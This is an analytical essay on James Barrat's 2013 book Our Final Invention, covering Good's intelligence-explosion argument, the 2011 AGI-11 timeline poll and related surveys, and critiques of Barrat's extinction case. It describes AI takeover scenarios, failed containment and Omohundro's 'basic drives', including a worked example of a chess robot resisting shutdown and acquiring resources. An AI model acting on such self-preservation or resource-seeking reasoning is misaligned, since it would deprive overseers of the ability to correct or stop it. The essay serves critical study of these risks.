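# James Barrat's Our Final Invention (2013) and its poll on when artificial general intelligence will arrive

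## The book, its author and the thinkers it drew on

*Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era* is a non-fiction book by James Barrat, an American documentary filmmaker, about the danger that artificial intelligence (AI) poses to human survival. Thomas Dunne Books published it on October 1, 2013. Barrat wrote it for readers with no technical background and based its sixteen chapters largely on interviews with people who were designing AI systems or theorising about them. He argues in the first chapter that AI could drive humanity to extinction, and that this is likely "if we do not begin preparing very, very carefully now".

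By the time *Our Final Invention* came out in 2013, Barrat had spent about twenty years making films for National Geographic, Discovery, PBS and other broadcasters. His lecture agency, Macmillan Speakers, lists *The Gospel of Judas* and *Herod's Lost Tomb* among the best known. He first dealt with AI in his work in 2000, on a television film about the making of *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In a Smithsonian magazine interview, *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?*, Barrat recalled talking to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the novelist Arthur C. Clarke for that film. Kurzweil and Brooks expected intelligent machines to be a blessing, but Clarke expected people to compete with them and lose. Barrat had been an enthusiast until then, and Clarke's answer led him to ask AI researchers what could go wrong. He told Mountain Beltway in *A conversation with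 James Barrat* (2017) that he chose a book because the subject holds too much information for a film.

The book uses four related terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across a broad range of intellectual tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more intelligent than any human. An intelligence explosion is a process that could lead from AGI to ASI, in which a machine better than humans at designing machines designs still better ones. A hard takeoff is a rise from human level to superintelligence that takes only hours, days or weeks, too little time for people to respond.

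"Singularity" has several meanings. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who popularized the word, used it in *Technological Singularity* (1993) for the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and "our old models must be discarded". Kurzweil ties it to accelerating technological change. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), takes its core meaning to be the intelligence explosion itself. He distinguishes this from a looser sense, unpredictable change, and a strict sense in which speed and intelligence become infinite. Barrat prefers the term "intelligence explosion", according to 33rd Square's *James Barrat on Our Final Invention* (2013). The choice matters because a forecast that Kurzweil draws from hardware trends could fail without weakening the argument for an intelligence explosion.

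### I. J. Good's argument

That argument comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who broke German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War and later taught at Virginia Tech. In 1960 IBM asked Good to evaluate the Perceptron, an early neural network (a program loosely modelled on connected brain cells), and he came to think that such networks were as likely as ordinary programming to produce an intelligent machine. He gave talks on the idea in 1962 and 1963 and worked them into a paper. Its central paragraph, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* transcribes, runs in five steps:

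1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

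The first three steps are close to true by definition, but the fourth needs more support. Chalmers argues that if people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, then a machine better than people at design can design something more intelligent than itself, and its successor can do the same. He also assumes that intelligence can be compared between systems and that no "defeater" intervenes, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest in building the next machine.

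Even so, the five steps don't establish how fast intelligence would grow. Improvements can continue forever and still level off: if each gain is half the size of the one before, their total never exceeds twice the first. Chalmers gets a fast explosion only by adding a second argument, about computer speed. Suppose each machine needs two years of its own working time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The first round takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the infinite series fits into four years. Chalmers acknowledges that physics rules out an infinite series, but he thinks the physical limits lie far above human ability. A hard takeoff therefore requires premises that Good's paragraph does not contain.

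Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because having children is easier. Good replied that if human-level machine intelligence were feasible at all, spending twice as much would probably produce ultraintelligence.

In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an online excerpt from the seventh chapter, Barrat complains that people who quote Good's (1965) *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* almost always omit its proviso about docility and its opening sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The complaint is fair. Chalmers's quotation and the one in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* paper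 both stop just before the proviso. Vinge kept the proviso but omitted the opening sentence.

The opening turns the argument into a plea to build the machine soon, which Barrat connects with the nuclear arms race and the other dangers of the 1960s. The proviso implies that control is uncertain and leaves the solution to the machine. This is odd, because the machine's advice on obedience would be useful only if it already obeyed.

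### The 1998 note

After Good's death in 2009, Barrat went to Blacksburg, Virginia, to talk to his friends. One of them was Leslie Pendleton, who had become Good's assistant in 1980 and looked after his affairs until he died. She told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, but she could not recall the occasion until the last day of the visit. It was in 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. Pendleton gave Barrat a copy among some other papers, and he read it in his car before driving home.

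In the note, Good recalled the opening sentence he had written in 1965 and said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". His reason was international competition, which he thought would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he wrote of himself, "He thinks we are lemmings."

This is good evidence of what Good believed late in life, though Barrat relies on it rather heavily. In his first chapter, Barrat writes that Good *concluded* that superintelligence is our greatest threat, but Good wrote only that he *suspects* it. Barrat also quotes just a few sentences. The last, that Man will probably construct "the deus ex machina in his own image", comes word for word from the summary of the 1965 paper, so it wasn't part of any change of mind. Virginia Tech kept the word "survival" when it reissued that paper in 2005, but a reprint would keep the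 old wording whatever Good had come to think.

Good had expressed this worry before 1998. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, which Luke Muehlhauser posted on the forum LessWrong as lukeprog (2012), collects his earlier remarks. In 1959 Good wrote that an intelligence explosion might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1970 he explained why an off switch might not help, since the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid and later replace them with robots. He wanted an association to study the safeguards, and hoped for a thorough discussion by 1980.

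Good saw both outcomes for forty years, but his emphasis shifted from believing that people needed the machine to suspecting that they would not survive it. This shift gave Barrat a fine story, but it doesn't make the five steps any stronger or weaker.

### Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, Goertzel and Omohundro

Barrat had always counted Good among the optimists, along with Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) based his forecasts on his "law of accelerating returns," which holds that information technologies improve exponentially. He expected a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that its conversation would be indistinguishable from a person's, and he expected the Singularity in 2045.

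AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how Kurzweil calculated the second date. He estimated that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars would buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year, it would then add at least 10²⁶ computations per second each year, his estimate for all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s a thousand dollars would buy 10²⁶, so the same annual spending would add a billion times the capacity of humanity. AI Impacts objects that there is no particular reason to place the rupture at a factor of a billion, and asks why the early 2030s would not be disruptive enough. The calculation covers only hardware. Kurzweil relied on reverse-engineering the brain for the software, arguing that brain scanning was also improving exponentially.

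In *James Barrat on the Singularity, AI and Our Final Invention*, the blogger Nikola Danaylov (2013), who had read an advance copy of Barrat's book, called it the most thorough "anti-The Singularity is Near book" he had come across. The two books did not differ much on timing, however. Barrat's publisher advertised human-level AI "in as little as a decade", and Quicksilber (2014) quotes a passage from Barrat's book that describes AGI as "due out in the next decade or two".

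Kurzweil and Barrat disagreed about what comes next. Kurzweil expects people to merge with the machines, first through brain implants and later by moving their minds into computers, so that superintelligence will be partly human and therefore safe. Barrat objected in the Smithsonian interview that humans are not reliably safe themselves, and that nobody knows how greater intelligence would affect a person's ethics, since it might multiply aggression. Kurzweil had addressed the dangers in his 2005 book, which has a chapter on promise and peril that includes a passage on protection from "unfriendly" strong AI.

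The term "friendly", as applied to AI, comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. The book draws on his claim that designers must build concern for humans into a machine before it becomes superintelligent, and Barrat adopts it almost unchanged. He reasons that a superintelligent machine would probably not let its makers alter its goals, so if friendliness is missing by then, only the machine could add it, and it would have little reason to. The machine would not need to hate humans to harm them, and Barrat likes to quote Yudkowsky's line that "you are made of atoms it can use for something else". In a review on the Bayesian Investor Blog, Peter (2014) describes the book as Yudkowsky's ideas in "a slightly more organized but less rigorous style".

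Yudkowsky forecast a Singularity by 2021 in an article he wrote as a young man, but he later marked it obsolete. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the institute did not know exactly when an intelligence explosion would occur and wanted to make its consequences good. Barrat therefore had to get dates from others, including the AI researchers he polled in 2011.

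Ben Goertzel was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to his curriculum vitae (Goertzel, 2021), he ran the AI company Novamente from 2001 to 2011, has chaired the OpenCog Foundation, which develops open-source AGI software, since 2008, and became chief scientist of a firm applying AI to financial markets in 2011. He and Pennachin edited *Artificial General Intelligence*, a book on AGI projects, including Novamente's. CogSci Summaries reports that he preferred the term "AGI" to "human-level AI", partly because humans may not have the smartest minds and partly because the human level is hard to define.

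The title of Goertzel's essay collection, *Ten Years to the Singularity If We Really Really Try*, is optimistic about timing but conditional on effort. While Barrat was writing, Goertzel also told him that the field needed a technical breakthrough. By 2017 Barrat thought that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was probably that breakthrough. In the book, Goertzel is both a source on how people might build AGI and part of the problem, because Novamente is on Barrat's list of organisations working towards human-level AI, a race he thinks has "insufficient safeguards".

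Barrat took the idea of basic drives from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. These drives are aims, such as self-preservation and gaining resources, that help a system reach almost any goal. Barrat names Omohundro, along with Good and Vinge, as a founder of the analysis of AI risk. He also describes Omohundro's proposal for "scaffolding", in which people use a provably safe AI to help build the next one and repeat the process at each generation.

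### AI in 2011 to 2013

The machines of the day were far from any of this. The most famous, IBM's Watson, beat human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011 by running many searches in parallel and assigning a probability to each answer. Neural networks recognised speech and handwriting and helped banks judge credit. Barrat acknowledged to Science Book a Day (2013) that AGI did not yet exist, though he saw Watson as the first of a new kind of computer and called Google's hiring of Kurzweil the "Manhattan Project of intelligent machines". Most researchers worked on narrow problems. Seth Baum noted in Scientific American's *Our Final Invention* review that those who aimed at general intelligence formed a small branch of the field, with its own society, journal and conferences. Barrat's list of organisations whose designs might reach human level is correspondingly short. It includes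 Google, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and the small companies Cycorp, Novamente, Numenta, Vicarious Systems and Omohundro's own Self-Aware Systems. In interviews Barrat added IBM and the National Security Agency.

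## The 2011 poll of AGI conference attendees

This small branch of the field held its fourth annual conference, AGI-11, in Mountain View, California, from August 3 to 6, 2011, with Google as host. An announcement on the conference website, *The Fourth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*, called the series the only major one devoted wholly to creating AI with general intelligence "at the human level and ultimately beyond". Barrat and Goertzel polled attendees on when they expected AGI and whether it would be good for humankind.

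Attendees of the 2011 AGI conference were emailed two multiple-choice questions after the event. Sixty people replied, out of more than 200 registrations, and all of them answered both questions. The first asked when AGI, "however I define it", would be "effectively implemented", and offered five choices: before 2030, 2030 to 2049, 2050 to 2099, after 2100, or never. The second asked whether it was true or false that AGI, again on the respondent's own definition, would be a net positive event for humankind. Respondents could also add comments. *AGI-11 survey* (Mills, 2018) summarised the poll for AI Impacts from a write-up in h+ Magazine.

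| When AGI will arrive | Share of replies | People implied |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 42% | 25 |
| 2030–2049 | 25% | 15 |
| 2050–2099 | 20% | 12 |
| After 2100 | 10% | 6 |
| Never | 2% | 1 |

The percentages come from Wait But Why's *Artificial Intelligence Revolution 2* (2015), which cites page 152 of Barrat's book. They fit the rounder figures in Mills, where nearly half of respondents expected AGI before 2030 and nearly 90% before 2100. They add up to only 99%. Rounding can't explain the gap, because with sixty respondents the only whole numbers that round to these percentages are those in the right-hand column, which total 59. Either the count omits one reply or one percentage is slightly wrong. On the second question, about 85% answered "true", or roughly 51 people against nine.

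### The median and the missing replies

The median reply, with half the others earlier and half later, falls between 2030 and 2049. To get a single year from that band, one has to assume something about the fifteen people in it. Suppose their expectations spread evenly over the twenty years. Since 42% had already chosen an earlier date, the median lies 8 points into a band that holds 25:

2030 + 20 × (50 − 42) / 25 ≈ 2036

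If all fifteen had instead been thinking of 2045, Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, the median would be 2045. The replies fit any year in the band.

The people who did not reply create a much larger uncertainty. If there were exactly 200 registrants, 140 did not reply and 25 are known to have chosen "before 2030". If none of the 140 agreed with those 25, the true share was 25 in 200, or 12.5%. If all 140 agreed, it was 165 in 200, or 82.5%. The 70-point range equals the share of registrants who did not reply.

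Both limits are very unlikely. But the sixty respondents were self-selected, so the usual margin of error for a random sample of that size, about 12 points either way, does not apply. Attendees with firm views on timing may well have been more willing to answer than those who thought the question unanswerable.

### Three other polls of the period

Researchers asked similar audiences similar questions before this poll and again soon after it. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a March 2009 survey of 21 people at the AGI-09 conference in Washington, all but four of whom said they were doing AI research. In January 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, handed out a questionnaire at its conference on machine intelligence. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 replies, a response rate of about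 41%.

Müller and Bostrom ran the largest of the three and reported it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In 2012 and 2013 they approached 549 people in four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of AGI-12 and a companion conference on AGI's impacts, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited authors in AI. Of these, 170 replied. The AGI-12 group is the closest to a repeat of Barrat's poll, since it drew on the same conference series sixteen months later. Its response rate was 65%.

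| Poll | Replies | What respondents put a date on | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 | 21 | AI that passes the Turing test | 2040 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2011 | 35 | A machine that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, all groups | 170 | A machine that matches or beats a typical person in most professions | 2040 |
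| Müller and Bostrom, AGI-12 group | 72 | As above | 2040 |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited authors | 29 | As above | 2050 |

Müller and Bostrom summarise their result as 2040 to 2050, the range of the four group medians. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) also lists 2040 for the most-cited authors, but 2040 is the figure for all the groups combined.

Although Mills calls the AGI-11 results fairly similar to those of AGI-09, the interpolated median of 2036 is less similar to these dates than it looks, partly because respondents were dating different milestones. At AGI-09, the same 21 people gave a median of 2030 for AI that could pass a third-grade school exam, 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for Nobel-quality research, so the choice of milestone alone moved the median by up to fifteen years.

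According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, some participants asked what the Turing test meant, and the pollsters told them to think of an hour's conversation, because a chatbot might get through five minutes by trickery. One respondent thought Nobel-level science would be easier than passing the test, since a machine posing as a human would have to hide its mental superiority.

Each respondent at AGI-11 decided privately which milestone the question referred to. Two people who ticked "before 2030" may therefore have expected very different machines, and two different answers may reflect only a different choice of milestone. The wording let Barrat and Goertzel avoid an argument about definitions with a roomful of specialists. Müller and Bostrom instead coined a new term, "high-level machine intelligence", so that respondents would not bring their associations with "AGI" or "singularity" to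 the question, but they later wished they had said what they meant by "most" professions.

The AGI-11 poll also asked for a single time band, while the other three asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of AGI. Someone might give AGI a 40% chance of arriving before 2030, a 25% chance of arriving from 2030 to 2049, and a 35% chance of arriving later or never. The question didn't specify how to choose a band, so this person could equally reasonably pick "before 2030", because it is the most likely band, or 2030 to 2049, because the cumulative chance reaches 50% in that period.

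Respondents' choice of a single band also doesn't show how unsure they were. In the Future of Humanity Institute's poll, the median year was 2028 for a 10% chance and 2150 for a 90% chance, more than a century apart. The AGI-12 group was more confident, but its median years, 2022 and 2065, were still 43 years apart. The 42% in Barrat's poll is the share of respondents who chose the band before 2030, not the probability they gave to AGI arriving by then.

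The polls also don't confirm one another as independent studies would. Goertzel helped run two of them, and Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, helped run the other two. Müller and Bostrom mention a significant overlap between the people at AGI-09 and those at the institute's 2011 conference. Anders Sandberg, who ran the 2011 poll with Bostrom, noticed the problem at the time. Blogging as Anders3 (2011), he wrote that people who answer such surveys "seem to have a fairly similar mental model".

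### The question about benefit

The true-or-false question is the weakest part of the AGI-11 poll. A respondent who saw a 60% chance of a wonderful future and a 40% chance of extinction had to choose between "true" and "false", and either answer would have been misleading. In many of the comments, respondents complained about the survey's structure and suggested more or different options.

Other polls give some idea of what a better question would have found. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The AGI-12 group, who had gathered to work on AGI or discuss its impacts, gave an average of 53% to the two good outcomes and 36% to the two bad ones, including 24% to an "existential catastrophe". The most-cited authors, who worked outside the AGI field, gave catastrophe only 8%.

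Many individual respondents to Sandberg and Bostrom's survey likewise put strong weight on both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome. At AGI-09, the pollsters asked about three possible builders of the first AI to pass the Turing test: an open-source project, the US military and a profit-seeking company. Four of the 21 respondents put the chance of a bad outcome for humanity above 60% in all three cases.

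The AGI-12 figures come from a different sample, and the companion conference dealt with risk, though only seven of the 111 people came for that conference alone. Still, a community could answer "true" by a large majority and also see a one-in-four chance of catastrophe. The 85% figure is therefore weak evidence of whether AGI-11's attendees thought the technology safe, and Barrat's case against their optimism depends on their having thought so.

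### Whether AGI researchers forecast too early

The conference announcement referred to the "necessity – and feasibility" of returning to AI's original goal of human-like general intelligence. People who thought that goal was impossible had little reason to register, so it is unsurprising that only one respondent answered "never".

A 2006 poll at another conference got very different answers. The organisers of AI@50, held at Dartmouth College for the field's fiftieth anniversary, asked when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom obtained the unpublished results. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said more than fifty years and another 41% said never, compared with 2% who said never in Barrat's poll. The AI@50 wording was stricter, since "every other aspect" could include emotions or consciousness, but this can hardly explain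 the whole difference.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* explains why forecasts from such samples should be biased toward early dates. People differ in how soon they expect human-level AI, partly for reasons unrelated to what they know, such as temperament. Those who expect it sooner are more likely to enter AI, and within AI the most optimistic are more likely to choose AGI. A poll of AGI researchers therefore draws on people who were optimistic before they became experts. People also generally underestimate how long their own projects will take, which pushes the forecasts earlier too.

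As evidence, AI Impacts points to a collection of published predictions in which the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside AGI. The samples are small, with 13 statements from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers since 2000. AI Impacts also accepts that superior knowledge could explain the gap, and treats two decades as roughly the most that selection could account for.

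Müller and Bostrom's survey allows a cleaner comparison, because all their groups answered the same question. The AGI-12 group's date for a 50% chance was ten years earlier than that of the most-cited authors. Its date for a 90% chance was five years earlier, and its date for a 10% chance only two. If selection explains the whole difference, it makes the 50% date earlier by perhaps a decade. But only 29 of the hundred most-cited authors replied, and they may also have been unusually interested in the subject.

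Müller and Bostrom also worried that people who had not replied to their poll might hold different views from those who had. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, had refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents from the philosophy conference and the most-cited list and pressed them by personal email. Only three answered, too few to settle the question, though the two from the most-cited list expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than their group had. They did not try the same with the AGI-12 group because it already seemed biased towards early dates.

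*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that this group was also the most likely to respond. It supplied 72 of the 170 replies, so it strongly influenced the combined median of 2040. The 2017 paper predicted that experts outside AGI would be more cautious, and they were. The median date for a 50% chance was 2061 among 200 AI experts and 2065 among 101 robotics experts. But the median among 548 non-experts was 2039, close to that of the AGI researchers. This fits poorly with a simple version of the selection argument, under which people outside the field should expect AI later than those inside it.

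Defenders of the AGI polls reply that these respondents knew the work best. AI Impacts itself grants that AGI researchers "probably have the most relevant expertise", since their projects are the closest to human-level AI. Goertzel and colleagues argued for the same reason that their respondents' predictions deserved careful consideration, though they too advised "multiple grains of salt". They also had some evidence that the respondents were sincere. Most of those polled at AGI-09 doubted that a massive increase in funding would speed progress much, and several thought it would slow progress, although they would have been the first to benefit from the money.

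Sincerity and technical knowledge don't guarantee a good forecast, however. A researcher may understand the obstacles in a current project well and still have no idea how many more will follow. Nobody in 2011 had a record of predicting AGI correctly, because it had not happened. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats this as the most important limit on expert surveys.

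The same review describes a "moving horizon", a tendency to predict that AGI is 15 to 25 years away, no matter when the prediction is made. Barrat's interpolated median was 25 years away, at the top of that range. The evidence for the pattern is limited, and at least one early poll doesn't fit it. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists, whose median estimate was 50 years. Still, the pattern is a reason to doubt that the 2036 median reflected much specific knowledge of the state of research in 2011.

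For Barrat's poll, the selection argument seems the stronger of the two. It means the poll is fair evidence of what some committed AGI researchers and their sympathisers believed in 2011, but poor evidence of what AI researchers in general did. It doesn't prove that the early dates are wrong.

### How others used the result

The best-known essay to reuse the poll blurred this distinction. Published in 2015 on the popular blog Wait But Why, it presented the poll directly after Müller and Bostrom's survey and called the outcomes "pretty similar". It named the conference but left out the number of replies and the response rate. It also labelled the second band "By 2050: 25%", which looks like a running total, though the figure covers only those who chose 2030 to 2049.

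The essay said that "over two thirds" of participants expected AGI by 2050, but the implied counts are forty people out of sixty, which is exactly two thirds. It also described the share who thought AGI would never come, only 2%, as striking. That share was one person, and the poll was taken at a conference for people trying to build AGI. The essay then used Müller and Bostrom's figures and its own guess to estimate that superintelligence would arrive around 2060, and said that many of the best-informed people would find that date reasonable.

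## The 2013 argument and its reviewers

When AGI will arrive is only the first question in *Our Final Invention*. Barrat's case for extinction depends on six claims, some of which he argues for himself and some of which he takes from others:

1. Someone will build AGI. Barrat argues for this from his own reporting on companies, governments and military funding.
2. The AGI will improve itself. He takes this from Good and Omohundro.
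3. It will quickly become ASI. Barrat takes the intelligence explosion from Good and illustrates its speed with a story.
4. It will acquire drives that its makers did not intend. He takes this from Omohundro.
5. People will be unable to contain it. Barrat argues for this mainly with analogies.
6. Human extinction is therefore likely unless people start preparing early. This conclusion is Barrat's own.

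His evidence for the first claim is mostly about motive. Derrek Hopper, whose review of the book gives page references, places it in the third and fourth chapters, where Barrat describes "stealth companies" that work without publicity and says that DARPA funds some portion of almost all AI research. He argues that the first company or country to succeed would gain so much that its rivals could not risk stopping.

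Barrat insisted that Google must have an AGI project, although Google's Peter Norvig denied it. Barrat's evidence was that Google would want such a machine. Peter, who writes the Bayesian Investor blog, thought the obvious conclusion was instead that Google did not yet believe it had the skill to do useful work on AGI.

### The Busy Child

In his first chapter, Barrat imagines an AI that its makers call the Busy Child. It runs on a supercomputer at 36.8 petaflops, or 36.8 million billion calculations per second, which he puts at about twice the speed of a human brain. It keeps rewriting its own program, and each rewrite takes minutes and makes it 3% more intelligent. Its makers disconnect it from the internet as a precaution, and it passes human-level intelligence soon afterwards. Within two days it is a thousand times more intelligent than any human.

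The arithmetic works if the count starts at human level. Each 3% builds on the gains before it, so after n rewrites the machine's intelligence has grown by a factor of 1.03ⁿ. A thousandfold gain therefore takes

n = ln 1000 / ln 1.03 ≈ 234 rewrites,

or one every 12 minutes over two days. The size of the percentage matters surprisingly little. At 1% per rewrite and the same pace, the machine would need 695 rewrites and just under six days, which is still a hard takeoff.

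What matters is that the percentage never falls, however many improvements the machine has already found. Small changes to that assumption give very different results:

| What each rewrite adds | Gain after 234 rewrites (two days) | Rewrites needed for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of the current level | About 1,000 times | 234 |
| 3% of the starting level | 8 times | 33,300, or about 285 days |
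| 3% at first, then a percentage that shrinks by a hundredth of itself each time | 15 times | Impossible: growth levels off just below 20 times |

There is good reason to expect the gains to shrink, because programmers usually find the easy improvements first. The Busy Child also has no network connection and so can't acquire more hardware, which means the whole thousandfold gain has to come from better code. Good's argument supports the opposite view, since a more intelligent machine might find the harder improvements at least as quickly. The central question about a hard takeoff is which effect would be stronger, and Barrat assumes an answer by keeping the gain at a constant 3%.

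The thousandfold figure is also hard to interpret. The Busy Child measures itself with IQ tests, but an IQ score only ranks a person against other people. Someone who scores 140 isn't twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70. Barrat adds that the machine solves problems billions or even trillions of times faster than a human. Computers have long been that fast at arithmetic, but to think that much faster in general, a machine with twice the raw speed of a brain would need code at least half a billion times more efficient than whatever the brain uses.

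Peter called superintelligence within hours the weakest claim in the book. He wrote, citing Eric Baum's *What Is Thought?*, that a large fraction of people who had worked on AGI dismissed the idea as too improbable to deserve much attention. He added that Barrat gave them no reason to reconsider. He also wanted Barrat to discuss an AGI that takes years to become superhuman. A slow rise could still end badly, but people would have time to notice and correct faults, so Barrat's fifth claim, that nobody could contain the machine, would need a separate argument.

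### Omohundro's drives

*The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007, revised January 2008) lists the four drives that Barrat uses: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Omohundro's better-known paper, *The basic AI drives* (2008), covers much of the same material, but its abstract leaves out creativity and adds drives to clarify goals and protect them from modification. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

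He explained the reasoning in a ten-minute talk in March 2008, which he later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). His example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. More efficient algorithms would help it play better in every future game, so it has a strong reason to improve itself. If someone switches it off, it plays no more games, so it has a reason to prevent that. Computing power would help it choose better moves, and Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that money would buy it chess books and tutors. Creativity, the fourth drive, leads a system to develop new concepts, algorithms and devices that serve its goal.

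For example, suppose the robot values only the games it wins, expects to win 1,000 more if it keeps running, and estimates a 1% chance of preventing its shutdown. Resisting is then worth 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 games and cooperating is worth none, so the robot resists. The calculation doesn't include harm to people. The robot would have cooperated if its designers had added a penalty of more than 10 games for resisting, which is why Omohundro's proviso about counteracting the drives is so important. But it is hard to think of every harmful action that needs a penalty.

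The calculation assumes that the robot multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the action with the highest total, which economists call maximising expected utility. Omohundro argued that self-improving systems would converge on this method because any other way of choosing wastes resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep paying to travel in a circle without ending up better off. A machine that examined its own design would find and remove such flaws.

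People are a partial counterexample to Omohundro's argument. They have inconsistent preferences, lose a little money because of them and mostly don't try to become perfectly rational. Many turn down chances of wealth and power. A machine might tolerate small losses too, especially if nobody was exploiting it. Omohundro therefore makes a convincing case that an AI could develop these drives, but Barrat's argument depends on the stronger claim that almost any advanced AI would develop them, which requires further assumptions about how people build it.

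The psychologist Gary Marcus criticized this step in *The New Yorker* in October 2013. Barrat had quoted Omohundro's remark that a smart enough chess robot might also want to build a spaceship. Marcus called this a "glib presumption" and pointed out that chess machines such as IBM's Deep Blue had never shown any interest in acquiring resources.

Deep Blue is a weak counterexample, however. Its only possible actions were chess moves, and the positions it evaluated did not include being switched off. The argument about drives applies to a system that can act in the wider world and predict the results. Omohundro did invite the confusion by telling his 2008 audience that his conclusions covered every system discussed at that conference, once the system was powerful enough. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a hostile post on a Utrecht University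 project blog, takes Omohundro's paper to be about AIs "of the kind we already have", but the paper's abstract limits the claim to "sufficiently advanced" ones.

Marcus then conceded much of the point. He wrote that machines' goals could change as they get smarter, and that once computers can reprogram and improve themselves, nobody can simply dismiss the risk of a contest over resources. In Omohundro's slightly different view, the chess robot's final goal stays the same, but the robot gains new means of reaching it as it becomes more capable. On that view, one would expect the machines of 2013 to lack such behaviour, so its absence was not evidence for or against Barrat's argument.

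The objection continued to annoy Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reduced the case for self-preservation to one conditional about a chess player that can't play if someone turns it off. He said his nine-year-old nephew understood it easily, yet very smart people kept arguing against it. The conditional is hard to fault, but it assumes a machine that already has a goal, understands what a shutdown is and can act to prevent it. Critics can accept the logic and still doubt that engineers will build such a machine.

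Marcus had fewer doubts about the first of Barrat's claims. He noted that Kurzweil expected human-level AI in less than two decades. Marcus's own estimate was "at least double that", or the middle of the century at the earliest, mainly because computers had made so little progress with common sense. He still thought it likely that machines would surpass people at almost everything before 2100, and he concluded that Barrat was right to ask about the risks.

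### From drives to extinction

Barrat seems to contradict himself about how much anyone can know about a superintelligent machine. He relies on theorists who say they can work out its drives, but a few pages later he writes that any behaviour people imagine for it is "potentially as true as any other". These claims could both be right if he means that we can know what a machine would aim for but not how it would go about it, just as a weak chess player can confidently predict that a strong program will win but can't predict its next move. But he can't then use the machine's unpredictability as a reason to expect the worst, since an unpredictable machine might also be harmless.

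Barrat argues that containment would fail because a few people would have to control something far more capable than they are. They would have to succeed every time, and a single failure could be catastrophic. To convey the gap, he asks readers to imagine being prisoners guarded by mice. The comparison applies only if the gap is already enormous, so his claim depends heavily on the hard takeoff.

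Barrat's historical analogies are also narrow. Peter complained that all the book's examples of an advanced civilisation meeting a less advanced one involved Europeans and Native Americans. He suggested adding Japan's contact with the West after centuries of isolation, and even the merger that turned free-living bacteria into mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Barrat also compares AI in 2013 with nuclear physics in the 1930s. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a review essay on the books by Barrat, Kurzweil and Bostrom, Berke draws a more hopeful lesson from nuclear weapons, because cooperation and safeguards helped avert the disasters people had predicted.

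Barrat's example of how extinction might happen involves microscopic machines that copy themselves and convert the world's matter into something useful to the ASI. He says that if each copy takes a minute and a half, one replicator will become more than 68 billion in ten hours. These numbers don't match. Sixty-eight billion is about 2³⁶, so reaching it in ten hours would take one doubling every 16 minutes and 40 seconds. That is exactly 1,000 seconds, which suggests that the minute and a half is the mistake. At Barrat's stated speed, the replicators would pass 68 billion in 54 minutes. Ten hours would allow 400 doublings and produce about 10¹²⁰ replicators, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

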